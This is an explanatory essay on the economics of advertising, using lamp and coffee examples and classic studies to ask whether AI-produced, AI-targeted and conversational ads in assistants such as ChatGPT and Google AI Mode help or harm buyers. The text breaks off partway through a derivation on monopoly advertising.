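# Does AI-Scaled Persuasive Advertising Help or Harm Its Audience? The Economics of Advertising Applied to AI

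## What advertising is and where AI enters it

Advertising is communication that a seller pays for in order to sell more. It includes posters, television spots, sponsored search results and the boxed ads that OpenAI began placing under ChatGPT's answers in February 2026. Economists were slow to study whether advertising helps or harms the people who see it, and they still disagree. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, attributes part of the delay to the theory of perfect competition, which occupied much of economists' effort in the nineteenth century. In that theory, buyers have fixed tastes and already know every price and quality, so an ad gives them no reason to act differently. A theory of advertising has to relax at least one of these assumptions, and the choice of which to relax largely determines whether advertising helps or harms buyers in the theory.

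### Demand and surplus

In a hypothetical town, one shop sells lamps and five people each want one. They would pay at most $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10, and each lamp costs the shop $5. Demand is the relation between the price and the number of lamps sold. The shop would sell one lamp at $50, three at $30 and five at $10. It makes the most profit at $30, where it earns $75 from three lamps.

Price elasticity measures how strongly sales react to price. It is the percentage change in the quantity sold divided by the percentage change in the price, ignoring the minus sign. If the shop cut its price by a third, from $30 to $20, its sales would rise by a third, from three lamps to four, so the elasticity is 1. Demand is elastic when the figure is above 1, meaning that buyers drop away quickly when the price rises, which holds prices down. When the figure is below 1, demand is inelastic, and a seller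 can charge more without losing many customers.

Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for their purchases, minus what they did pay. At a price of $30, the buyer willing to pay the most gains $20, the next gains $10 and the third gains nothing, so consumer surplus is $30. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus sellers' profits after all costs, including advertising. Here it is $105.

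### Why buyers respond to ads

Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the late nineteenth century, distinguished between constructive and combative advertising. Constructive advertising tells people that a product exists, where to find it and what it does, which Marshall thought saved them trouble. Combative advertising repeats itself to pull buyers from one firm to another, and he thought much of it was a waste. Economists now call this effect business stealing, meaning that one seller gains sales only because a rival loses them.

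Economists have since developed three fuller views. On the informative view, advertising tells buyers about products, prices or quality that they would otherwise have to search for. It makes demand more elastic because more people can compare offers, which strengthens competition and helps new firms enter the market. On the persuasive view, advertising changes what buyers want and creates loyalty to brands that may differ very little. It makes demand less elastic, which lets established firms charge more and keeps new ones out. On the complementary view, tastes are stable and advertising changes how much a buyer gets from the advertised product, as when a well-advertised watch brings its wearer more prestige. Such an ad may be worth something to the buyer even if it carries no information, so economists can use their ordinary methods to ask whether the market supplies too much or too little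 advertising.

Bagwell finds all three views plausible at some level, but says evidence from particular industries strongly suggests that none of them holds everywhere. A single ad can also do several things at once. A lamp ad that prints the price under a photograph of an enviable living room both informs and persuades, and it may also make the lamp more pleasant to own.

### How platforms sell ads

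Newspapers traditionally sold ad space at a listed price. An online platform, the website or app with space to sell, usually holds an automated auction each time someone opens a page or asks a question. Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, describes both payment methods. The advertiser sets a maximum bid, and a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" picks the ad. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

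"Second-price" means the winner pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up. Relevance matters because the platform earns nothing from a high bid on an ad that nobody clicks. A common way to weight bids is to multiply each by the estimated chance of a click. Suppose one lamp shop bids $4 a click and 2 in 100 viewers would click its ad, while another bids $3 and 5 in 100 would click. The first ad is worth 8 cents a view to the platform and the second 15 cents, so the lower bidder wins. It pays $1.60 a click, the amount at which its ad would also be worth 8 cents a view.

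Many advertisers no longer manage bids of this kind by hand. In Google's Performance Max, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some text and images, and Google's software handles the bidding and decides where the ads run (Qiu and Mei, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). OpenAI sells a similar service, in which an advertiser can ask for conversions, which are actions such as a purchase that the advertiser's own site reports back. The system looks for people likely to take those actions, though under one billing option the advertiser still pays by the click. By 31 August 2026, most ChatGPT ad campaigns used per-click or outcome-optimised bidding, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Agencies and outside software firms can set budgets and bids for their clients, but OpenAI's own system makes "all delivery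 decisions" (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*).

A recorded conversion does not prove that the ad caused the purchase. Someone on the way to buy a lamp may see the shop's ad, click it and buy, and the software will count a conversion although the ad changed nothing. An ad's incremental effect is the purchases that would not have happened without it. Software that maximises recorded conversions will tend to show ads to people who were going to buy anyway, unless someone runs an experiment that withholds the ad from a comparison group.

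### What AI does in advertising

The deployer of an AI system is whoever sets its objective and profits from it, which may be an advertiser, an ad platform or the company behind an AI assistant. The audience is the people whose choices the content is meant to influence. AI now has three roles between deployer and audience, and the loose term "scale" means something different in each.

One role of AI in advertising is to produce the ads. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced tools that write an ad from a few prompts (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). An advertiser can enter a web address or a goal and get suggested text and images, and the system can fit the wording to the conversation and translate it into the user's language, according to a report on the Korean news site iNews24 (최, 2026, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*). The cost per message falls close to the cost of the computing,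 so an advertiser who once paid a copywriter for a handful of versions can generate thousands and test them against each other.

Testing more versions of an ad helps, but with diminishing returns. If the versions' click rates follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 versions to 1,000 roughly doubles the advantage. Even then, the advertiser has to show each version to enough people to identify the best one, however cheap the versions are to write. Testing also doesn't reveal why a version wins, so a clearly stated price and an exaggerated claim both count as successes if both bring clicks.

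AI's second role is to decide who sees which ad. Software did this long before chatbots, using search terms and browsing records, but conversations can reveal more about each person. Someone who types "desk lamp" into a search box reveals little, but may tell an assistant about a rented room, tired eyes and a budget of $40. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content, and uses them to find closely matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads. If the user has left personalisation on, past chats and saved memories can also affect the choice. All this allows closer tailoring, which can help a buyer find the right lamp sooner but can also pick out the buyer who is easiest to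 talk into an expensive one.

The third role is to talk with the buyer. A poster can't respond if a passer-by thinks the advertised lamp is too heavy for a plaster wall. A salesperson can, but salespeople have to be paid, which is a reason to reserve them for more expensive goods. An AI system can have that conversation with every potential buyer of a $30 lamp. OpenAI is openly testing this with some American advertisers. After clicking an ad in ChatGPT, a user can question a "Sponsored Agent", a separate, labelled chatbot that the business pays for. A general assistant can play a similar role without showing an ad, because people ask it what to buy and it has to name a product.

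### Which assistants carry ads

ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads are labelled and appear below the response, one ad unit at a time. More expensive plans have no ads, and OpenAI excludes ads from temporary chats and conversations about health or politics. In October 2026, OpenAI added a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT is generating a picture and disappears when the picture is ready (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The tests began in the United States on 9 February 2026, and the programme had reached 89 countries by 22 October, EconoTimes reported.

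Google has ads in two AI search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear among ordinary search results. According to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, ads can run above or below the summaries in all of the more than 200 markets that have them, and inside the summaries in some of those markets. AI Mode is a conversational version of search. When Google announced its first ad tests there, it said that ads might appear below the responses and "integrated into" them, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop*.

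Ads have spread quickly in AI Mode since then. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 Google extended them from the United States to ten more countries, including India, Canada, Australia and Nigeria, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow before the end of the year. American users now also see ads under follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) adds that American advertisers cannot opt out of these placements, and that Google does not report results separately for each turn of the conversation. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example of a single answer to a shopping query with four sponsored placements. Google is still preparing ads for its chatbot, the Gemini app, which is a separate product. In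 early December the company was hiring an engineering director to build them, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026).

The best survey of the other large assistants is by Qiu and Mei, who reviewed the companies' official documents as of May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot placed ads below its answers, chose them based on the whole conversation and introduced each with a line on how it related to the chat. Meta disclosed no paid placement inside Meta AI, but said it might use people's conversations with the assistant to choose the ads they see on its other services. Perplexity, an AI search company, showed products that users could buy on the spot and said that sellers could not pay to be included. Anthropic promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads. Qiu and Mei found no official account of ads in Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le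 Chat. They also found no working product that openly auctions a place in the generated text, although researchers have designed such auctions, some of which run token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

### Behaviour, total surplus and the audience

Suppose the lamp shop now spends $12 on an ad, keeps its price at $30 and sells a fourth lamp, and that this sale is incremental, meaning it would not have happened without the ad. After paying $5 for the lamp and $12 for the ad, the shop is $13 better off. Whether anyone else is better off depends on who bought the lamp.

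| Who buys the fourth lamp | Change in the buyer's surplus | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| A sixth person, who would pay $35 but had not heard of the shop | +$5 | +$18 |
| The person who would have paid $20, and whom the ad makes willing to pay $35, judged by the old taste | −$10 | +$3 |
| The same person, judged by the new taste | +$5 | +$18 |
| A customer of a rival shop that sells the same lamp at the same price and cost | $0 | −$12 |

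The shop's accounts are the same in every row. In the last row, the ad is still profitable for the shop, but the rival loses $25 of profit, the buyer gets the same lamp as before, and society loses the cost of the ad. In the second row, total surplus rises even though the buyer is worse off, because the shop gains $13 and the buyer loses $10. A real campaign may also change the price, in which case the three existing customers gain or lose too.

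The second and third rows describe the same person, ad and purchase. They differ only in the welfare standard, which is the set of preferences used to judge whether a choice is good or bad for the person making it. The persuasive view gives a reason to use the person's old taste, as the second row does. On the complementary view, the lamp really has become worth $35 to its owner, so the third row is right. Sales figures can't show which standard to use, because the purchase is the same under both.

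## Advertising as information

On the informative view, an ad changes what a buyer knows but not the buyer's tastes, so we don't have to choose between old and new tastes when judging the purchase. The argument that ads lead to lower prices and better-suited products starts with the time and money buyers spend searching without them.

### Search costs and prices

Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, started from the fact that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. A buyer who wants the lowest price has to approach several dealers, which mainly takes time.

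In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers of a product ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who tries one seller pays $2.50 on average. Trying two lowers the average to $2.25, because the buyer has a three in four chance of finding at least one who asks $2. A third seller saves another 12.5 cents on average, and a fourth about 6 cents. A sensible buyer stops when the next visit would cost more than it would save on average, so some people still pay $3 and the sellers who charge it stay in business.

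An ad that lists a price saves buyers from visiting the seller to learn it. As more buyers find out that some sellers charge $2 for an item, those charging $3 lose customers until they cut their prices or close. But Stigler also pointed out that advertising costs money, and that this cost hardly depends on the item's value. Advertising is especially expensive for goods that few of a newspaper's readers want.

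How far prices fall can depend on what it costs to start advertising. Robert and Stahl (1993), in *Informative Price Advertising in a Sequential Search Model*, studied a market in which shopping trips are costly and stores choose how much to advertise their prices. In their model, if the first bit of advertising costs exactly nothing, new stores entering the market drive it to perfect competition. AI tools that write ads bring sellers closer to that condition, though sellers still have to pay for ad space.

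Lester Telser looked for signs of this competition in 1964, in a study that Bagwell considers central to the informative view. Across 42 consumer-goods industries, Telser found only a very weak link between advertising and concentration, measured by the combined market share of the four largest firms. In food, soap and cosmetics, market shares were less stable where firms advertised more. Both results are consistent with newcomers using ads to enter a market. The evidence is indirect, however, and critics replied that concentration is a poor measure of market power. Telser also recognised that market power can itself encourage advertising, because a firm that has it keeps most of the extra sales from its ads.

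### Eyeglass prices with and without advertising

A more direct test compares places where sellers may advertise a product with places where they may not. *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (Benham, 1972) makes this comparison across American states, using a 1963 national survey of medical spending that recorded what people paid for eyeglasses. That year, about three-quarters of the states restricted eyeglass advertising, and several banned it completely.

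The 50 buyers in states with complete bans paid an average of $33.04 for their glasses, $6.70 more than the $26.34 paid by the 127 buyers in states with no restrictions. After adjusting for income, age, sex and family size, Benham put the difference at $7.48. Buyers in North Carolina, where the rules were strict, paid an average of $37.48, compared with $17.98 in Texas and the District of Columbia. That comparison included only 48 people, and North Carolina had other laws that tended to raise prices, so Benham treated the difference as an upper bound.

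The likely explanation is that advertising let large, low-priced sellers draw customers from a wide area. Clinics and commercial firms served 36% of the people surveyed in states that allowed advertising and 15% in states that banned it. Several firms told Benham that they would not enter a state where they could not advertise. One of them spent about $2 on ads per pair sold, much less than the difference in price. A lower market price also helps people who never see an ad.

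Benham found that few eyeglass ads in Illinois newspapers mentioned a price. In states that banned only price advertising, glasses cost just $1.32 more than in states with no restrictions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that even ads without prices can increase competition. But when the New York buyers are excluded, a ban on price ads appears to raise prices about as much as a complete ban.

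The survey did not record the quality of the glasses, so some of the cheaper ones may have been worse. Benham looked for evidence of this and found none. When he priced a pair with the same specification in 19 shops in 1971, the average was $25.90 in Texas and $31.70 in New Mexico, which restricted advertising. States with bans may also have limited competition in other ways. Adjusting for the number of optometrists and opticians per person made almost no difference, but Benham had no good measure of the other rules.

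Data from a single year also can't show what happens when a state changes its law. Kobayashi and Muris's *I Can See Clearly Now* explains that modern studies therefore tend to follow states over time, and reports that prices fell when bans on advertising by American professions were lifted. Muris chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which campaigned against such bans, so he is not a neutral observer. Eyeglasses may also be an unusually favourable case for advertising, because three manufacturers made about 90% of those worn in the United States and buyers could compare similar products.

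### What an expensive ad can signal

Many ads give no price and hardly any facts, but Phillip Nelson argued in two papers, published in 1970 and 1974, that even these ads can inform buyers. He separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can check before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear only in use. A buyer can see how a lamp looks before paying for it, but has to drink a coffee to know how it tastes. Anyone can claim that a coffee tastes good, so the claim is weak evidence, but the seller's willingness to pay for advertising may be better evidence.

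Bagwell finds three reasons for this in Nelson's work. Efficient firms gain most from extra sales, so a heavy advertiser is likely to offer a good deal. Sellers also aim their ads at the people who will value the product most. Finally, an ad reminds past customers of their experience, which helps the seller only if the experience was good. As he expected, Nelson reported that sellers of experience goods advertised more intensively and relied more on television relative to magazines. He admitted, however, that his classification of goods was somewhat arbitrary.

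In 1986 Milgrom and Roberts turned the argument into a formal model of a new product, in which the opening price and the spending on "uninformative" advertising can both signal quality. The model depends on repeat purchases. Suppose two companies each launch a coffee that sells for $10 a bag and costs $6 a bag to make, and each could get 1,000 people to try its coffee with a $10,000 campaign. People who try the good coffee buy five more bags on average, and nobody buys the bad coffee twice.

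| | Good coffee | Bad coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Bags sold per new customer | 6 | 1 |
| Profit before the cost of the campaign | $24,000 | $4,000 |
| Profit after the cost of the campaign | $14,000 | −$6,000 |

Only the maker of the good coffee can recover the $10,000, so a buyer who sees the campaign can infer that the coffee is good, even if the ad shows only a sunset. The same would be true of any campaign costing between $4,000 and $24,000. Nelson stressed that buyers don't need to work this out. People who buy whatever they see advertised will do well if the best sellers gain most from advertising.

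Richard Schmalensee objected in 1978 that poor products may be cheaper to make, so their makers may earn more from each person who tries them. If the bad coffee cost $1 a bag to make, its maker would earn $9 from every person who tried it. If people who tried the good coffee bought only one more bag, its maker would earn $8 per person. The maker of the bad coffee would then be willing to pay more for the same campaign, and a buyer would be right to distrust it.

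In 1984, Kihlstrom and Riordan worked out when advertising can signal quality. In one of their models, good firms eventually earn a reputation whether or not they advertise. Advertising can then signal quality only if quality requires special investments that raise fixed costs without changing the cost of each extra unit. In their other model, firms that don't advertise never earn a reputation, and advertising may signal quality even if the bad product is somewhat cheaper to make.

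Advertising spending can signal quality only if buyers can also recognise quality once they have used the product. They can't do this with a credence good, such as a vitamin pill that may or may not prevent illness years later. A useless pill can keep its customers as long as a useful one, so spending on ads is not evidence that a pill works. Advertising is also a weak signal of quality for products that people buy only once, unless buyers tell their friends about them.

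### Cheap content and costly attention

Suppose the coffee campaign spends $7,000 on making a beautiful film and $3,000 on showing it. If AI can make an equally beautiful film for almost nothing, the campaign costs $3,000, and the maker of the bad coffee earns $1,000 by running it. Viewers can then no longer judge the quality of the coffee from the quality of the film.

The cost of advertising can still keep some bad sellers out. The maker of the good coffee can pay up to $24 for each new customer, and the maker of the bad coffee only $4. If a click costs $3, the maker of the good coffee breaks even when one click in eight leads to a first purchase, while the maker of the bad coffee needs three in four. Weighting bids by relevance weakens this effect, because an exaggerated ad that attracts more clicks can win with a lower bid.

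Even where the filter works, buyers may not be able to see that it does. Most people know that a national television campaign is expensive, but someone who sees an ad under a chatbot's answer can't tell whether the seller paid for ten views or ten million. A single ad therefore shows little about how much the seller has at stake.

Freelance hiring is a close parallel, and there is data on how it lost a signal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send each employer a short proposal and a price. Before language models became common, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower price did. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once AI could do the tailoring, employers' willingness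 to pay for it fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful work.

The researchers then used the older data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total surplus fell by 1%. The employers, who correspond to the audience of an ad, gained slightly because workers competed harder on price and average wages fell by 5%. Buyers of advertised goods would be similarly protected only if sellers also cut prices in response to losing a signal.

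Buyers may also keep trusting a signal after it no longer indicates quality. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though generative AI is widely used. If buyers read ads the same way, sellers of poor products can profit from polished ads until buyers learn to ignore the polish.

AI-written ads can still be useful to buyers. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), a theoretical paper about careers, notes that AI-made work can have market value even when it signals nothing about the worker. Similarly, an AI-written ad that accurately states a lamp's price and weight is as useful as one written by a copywriter.

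### Too little advertising or too much

Sellers can run too few or too many ads, even when the ads are truthful and help buyers. In the lamp example, an extra sale at $30 earns the shop $25 before the cost of advertising. If the buyer is a newcomer who would have paid $35, the sale creates $30 of total surplus. An ad that costs $28 would be worth running, but the shop won't pay for it because $5 of the surplus goes to the buyer, so it advertises too little. Sellers can also advertise too much, because the shop would pay up to $25 for an ad that only takes the sale from a rival. Such an ad creates no surplus, since the shop gains only what the rival loses.

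In a model that Gerard Butters published in 1977, the market gets the amount exactly right. Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, sets out the mathematics. Each person would pay at most m for one unit of a product and buys at the lowest price in the ads that happen to arrive. A unit costs c to make and an ad costs h to send. If sellers send an average of a ads per person at random, a share of about e⁻ᵃ receives none, so the net surplus per person is

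W = (1 − e⁻ᵃ)(m − c) − ha

Total surplus is largest when a = ln((m − c)/h), where a is the average number of ads per buyer, m is the most a buyer will pay, c is the cost of producing the good, and h is the cost of sending an ad. New sellers keep entering until no ad is expected to make a profit. A seller who charges the highest price, m, sells only to people who received no other ad. That seller takes no sales from rivals and leaves the buyer no surplus, so the private gain from the ad equals the social gain. The ad breaks even when e⁻ᵃ(m − c) = h, so the market produces the number of ads that maximizes total surplus.

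Suppose people would pay $30 for a lamp that costs $5 to make. If it costs $1 to send an ad to one person, sellers send 3.2 ads per person, 4% of people never hear about a lamp, and the net surplus is $20.78 per person. If the cost falls to 10 cents, sellers send 5.5 ads per person, only 0.4% never hear about one, and the surplus rises to $24.35. Sellers make no profit on average, so buyers get the entire gain. Cheaper advertising is clearly good for the audience in this model, although it leaves out the time and annoyance of receiving ads.

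Schmalensee calls Butters's result "very delicate". When people who receive no ads can search for themselves, the same model produces too much advertising and too little search.

The balance also changes when products differ. In 1984 Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro studied ads that can guide people to the products that suit them best, and found that the market supplies too much advertising for a given number of firms. Creane and Manduchi (2019), in *Informative Advertising in Monopolistically Competitive Markets*, point out that this result relies on an approximation in which everyone receives at least one ad. The approximation leaves out the benefit of telling people about a product when they would otherwise buy nothing, which is the strongest reason to expect too little advertising. In 2008 Christou and Vettas gave examples with only a few firms in which the market supplied too little.

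Creane and Manduchi built a model with so many sellers that a close substitute may always be available. In their model, sellers always advertise too little, even when nearly everyone receives an ad. Extra ads are then less useful to society, but they also push down prices, so a seller's return falls even more than the benefit to society.

Theory therefore doesn't settle whether AI that makes informative ads cheaper is good or bad overall. AI could correct a shortage of advertising if it helps the maker of an unusual product reach people who have never heard of it. If it helps a fifth seller of the same lamp reach someone who has already seen four ads, most of the effect may be to move sales between rivals. Buyers can still gain in that case if the extra competition lowers prices, because the standard for the right amount of advertising in these models is total surplus, not consumer surplus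 alone.

### Targeting and personal prices

Targeting eases the problem Stigler saw with advertising goods that few people want. If one newspaper reader in 100 wants a lamp and each view costs a cent, reaching an interested person costs $1. If software can pick out a group in which one person in ten wants a lamp, the cost falls to 10 cents, as long as the price of a view stays the same. But other sellers bid for the same people, which raises the price and gives the platform part of the saving. A seller of golf clubs who once bought space in a golf magazine now bids for its readers against sellers of sports cars and Italian shoes.

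Better matching can also weaken competition. Suppose one shop sells brass lamps and another sells paper ones, each lamp costs the shop $5, and everyone would pay $40 for their favourite kind and $30 for the other. If people see both ads, a shop that charges $40 can lose its customers to the other shop if it charges less than $30. If each shop advertises only to people who already prefer its lamps, and those people don't look at other lamps, both shops can charge $40. Everyone gets their favourite kind and total surplus is as high as it can be, but consumer surplus is zero.

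Software with enough data about each person can go further and set personal prices. In the town with five lamp buyers, a single price of $30 gave them $30 of surplus, out of a total of $105. If the shop charged each person the most they would pay, it would sell all five lamps for $150. Total surplus would rise to $125, but all of it would be profit. If the shop instead kept the price at $30 and offered discounts only to the two people who would not buy at that price, total surplus would also be $125 and nobody would be worse off. Personal prices can therefore help or harm buyers, depending on whether the seller uses them to lower or raise prices. A rival with a cheaper offer limits how far prices can rise, as long as buyers find out about it.

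*Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) reviews research on ads targeted by people's online behaviour. It cites the economist Hal Varian's point that buyers may gain when a seller learns what they like, but may lose when a seller learns the most they would pay. Someone who asks an assistant for a lamp that is easy on tired eyes, and mentions a $40 budget, reveals something about both. The paper also cites a model by Amaldoss and He in which targeted ads can raise or lower prices, depending on how buyers' valuations are distributed.

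In the review, the companies that run the advertising systems benefit most clearly. Merchants' gains are less certain. In a randomised field experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang, ads worked best on people who were already likely to buy. The platform contributed 4.35% of the profit generated by the ads but charged the merchant about 8.12%. For the websites that show the ads, estimates of the share of revenue that depends on tracking range from about 4% to more than half.

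For buyers, the most relevant evidence is an online experiment that compared products from targeted ads with products from ordinary search results. The advertised products tended to cost more and come from lower-quality vendors, though the time saved on searching might make up for the higher price. The ads also exposed people to lesser-known sellers that did poorly in search. In a separate field experiment, people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer purchases, and people who removed one were less satisfied with their recent purchases. Acquisti worked on both experiments and Cheyre on the second, so in the review they are partly assessing their own findings. Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on buyers is mixed, and that studies of individual ads can't show what prices and products would be like in a market without targeting.

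## Advertising that changes tastes

Phillip Nelson thought that even an ad showing only a sunset could inform people about a coffee. Most economists who wrote about advertising before 1950 had a simpler explanation, which was that such an ad makes people want the coffee more. On this persuasive view, anyone judging whether the purchase benefits the buyer has to choose between the buyer's tastes before the ad and after it.

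### Wants that sellers create

In 1928 the British economist Dorothea Braithwaite published an early account of the persuasive view. Bagwell considers her account perceptive and unjustly forgotten. She treated people's demand before an ad as reflecting their true preferences. An ad that shifts demand then leads them to buy the wrong amounts, at prices that must also cover the cost of advertising. If a monopolist's ad increases demand, buyers can be better off, judged by their original tastes, only if the price falls. Even a lower price may not be enough, because the ad also leads people to buy extra units that, by those tastes, are worth less than they cost. Braithwaite accepted that the price might fall, since a larger market can let a factory produce at lower cost.

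Nicholas Kaldor added two arguments in 1950. First, sellers recover the cost of advertising through product sales instead of charging buyers for it separately, so there is no reason to expect the market to supply the right amount. Kaldor granted that ads carry some information, but it comes from an interested party, and he thought ads were a wasteful way to deliver it. Second, big firms can afford more advertising, which brings in sales that pay for still more, until a few firms share the market. These firms may produce more cheaply, but they also face less competition. Kaldor believed this had happened in Britain in the late nineteenth century, when manufacturers bypassed wholesalers by using brand names to appeal directly to shoppers. The new system had low production costs but high selling costs, and he doubted that the change justified the advertising.

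William Comanor and Thomas Wilson looked for signs of this market power in 41 American consumer-goods industries. In 1967 they reported higher profit rates where firms spent a larger share of their sales revenue on advertising, as one would expect if ads create loyalty that keeps rivals out. But the link can also run the other way, as Telser recognised. Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner had shown in 1954 that a monopolist makes the most profit by spending this share of its revenue on ads:

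advertising share = advertising elasticity ÷ price elasticity

The advertising elasticity is the percentage rise in sales that follows a 1% rise in advertising. If it is 0.1, the profit-maximizing share of revenue to spend on advertising is 5% when the price elasticity is 2, and 8% when the price elasticity is only 1.25. Buyers who react weakly to prices therefore give a seller a high margin and a reason to advertise, whether or not the ads change anyone's tastes.

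John Kenneth Galbraith drew a much broader conclusion in *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. He argued that a society that produces more may be no better off, because it also has more wants to satisfy. The usual reason for producing more goods is that people urgently want them, but Galbraith objected that this reason fails if production creates the wants. Production can create wants passively, when people want what their neighbours have, or actively, through advertising. He compared economists who praise production for satisfying such wants to someone applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning. A hungry man doesn't need an ad to tell him to eat, so Galbraith thought that any want an ad can create is not very urgent.

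Friedrich Hayek, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and wrote that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he argued that being learned doesn't make a want unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself". Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature, and few people think this makes the enjoyment worthless.

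Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Each producer tries to shape what people want, but so do its rivals, and Hayek thought the example of friends and neighbours was much more powerful. The consumer still chooses among all the offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. Part of the disagreement is therefore a factual one about how much one seller can change what one person wants.

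Hayek has the stronger argument about production in general, since where a want comes from doesn't show how much satisfying it is worth. But a purchase that someone was persuaded to make can still be a bad one, and Hayek himself wrote that people are "often persuaded to spend unwisely". Critics of the market weren't the only people uneasy about persuasion. *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (Steedman, 2011) quotes Frank Knight, a leading Chicago economist, who in 1934 counted sellers' persuasive influence over buyers among the market system's most fundamental weaknesses.

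### Three ways to judge the same ad

The lamp buyer whom an ad persuaded lost by the old taste and gained by the new one, but the price of the lamp stayed the same. An ad that changes tastes can also raise the price. Suppose a town has one coffee seller and all its households are alike, so that every figure can be given per household. A kilo of coffee costs the seller $2. Demand is

p = 10 − q

where p is the price of a kilo and q is the number of kilos a household buys. The first spoonful is worth $10 a kilo to the household, and the value of a little more coffee falls by $1 with each kilo it already has. The seller makes the most profit at a price of $6, where it sells 4 kilos and earns $16.

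The seller then spends $8 per household on an ad that moves demand to p = 12 − q, so that people are willing to pay $2 more for every kilo. The best price is now $7. The household buys 5 kilos and the seller earns $25, or $17 after paying for the ad. Profit rises by $1, so the ad is worth running.

The household used to buy 4 kilos for $24. They were worth $32 by its old tastes, which left a surplus of $8. It now buys 5 kilos for $35. They are worth $37.50 by those same tastes, so its surplus has fallen to $2.50.

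Judged by the household's new tastes, the 5 kilos are worth $47.50, which leaves a surplus of $12.50. But if we use the new tastes as the standard, we must also apply them to the coffee the household drank before the ad. Those 4 kilos were worth $40 by the new tastes and cost $24, which left a surplus of $16, so the household has still lost $3.50.

Judging a past purchase by later tastes can make sense when an ad gives people information. The textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare* (Tremblay and Tremblay, 2012) gives the example of an ad that tells people broccoli is good for them. Those who already ate it were getting the benefit without knowing. For an ad that only persuades, the chapter uses the tastes people had before seeing it as the standard.

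A third method is to value each purchase by the household's tastes at the time. The surplus was $8 before the ad and is $12.50 after it, so the household gains $4.50. This method counts the extra liking for every kilo as a real benefit, as the complementary view does.

| Standard | Household's surplus before | Household's surplus after | Change for the household | Change in total surplus if the ad costs $8 | Change in total surplus if the ad costs $1 |
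|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes | $8.00 | $2.50 | −$5.50 | −$4.50 | +$2.50 |
| New tastes | $16.00 | $12.50 | −$3.50 | −$2.50 | +$4.50 |
| Tastes at the time of each purchase | $8.00 | $12.50 | +$4.50 | +$5.50 | +$12.50 |

The first row also illustrates Braithwaite's point about prices. Judged by its old tastes, the household would gain only if the price fell from $6 to less than about $5.53. Between those prices, the harm from buying too much coffee outweighs the saving.

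### Why a monopolist advertises too much

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1976), published in the *Bell Journal of Economics* in 1978, Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman found a way to judge advertising without choosing between the old tastes and the new. Unlike Braithwaite, they counted the seller's profit as well as the buyers' surplus.

Suppose a monopolist advertises slightly more, which raises its sales by Δq and its price by Δp, and costs it Δk. Buyers were already buying up to the point where a little more was worth the price, p. A small ad barely changes that, so the extra units are worth about p each by the old tastes or the new. If each costs c to produce, the change in total surplus, W, is approximately

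ΔW ≈ (p − c)Δq − Δk

The seller also collects the higher price on the q units it was selling anyway, so the change in its profit, Π, is approximately

ΔΠ ≈ (p − c)Δq + qΔp − Δk

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − qΔp

The last term, quantity times the price rise, is money that moves from buyers to the seller, so it adds to profit without changing total surplus. A seller who wants the most profit keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing, which makes ΔΠ zero and ΔW about −qΔp. If advertising raises the price, the last bit of it lowers total surplus, and society would be better off with slightly less advertising.

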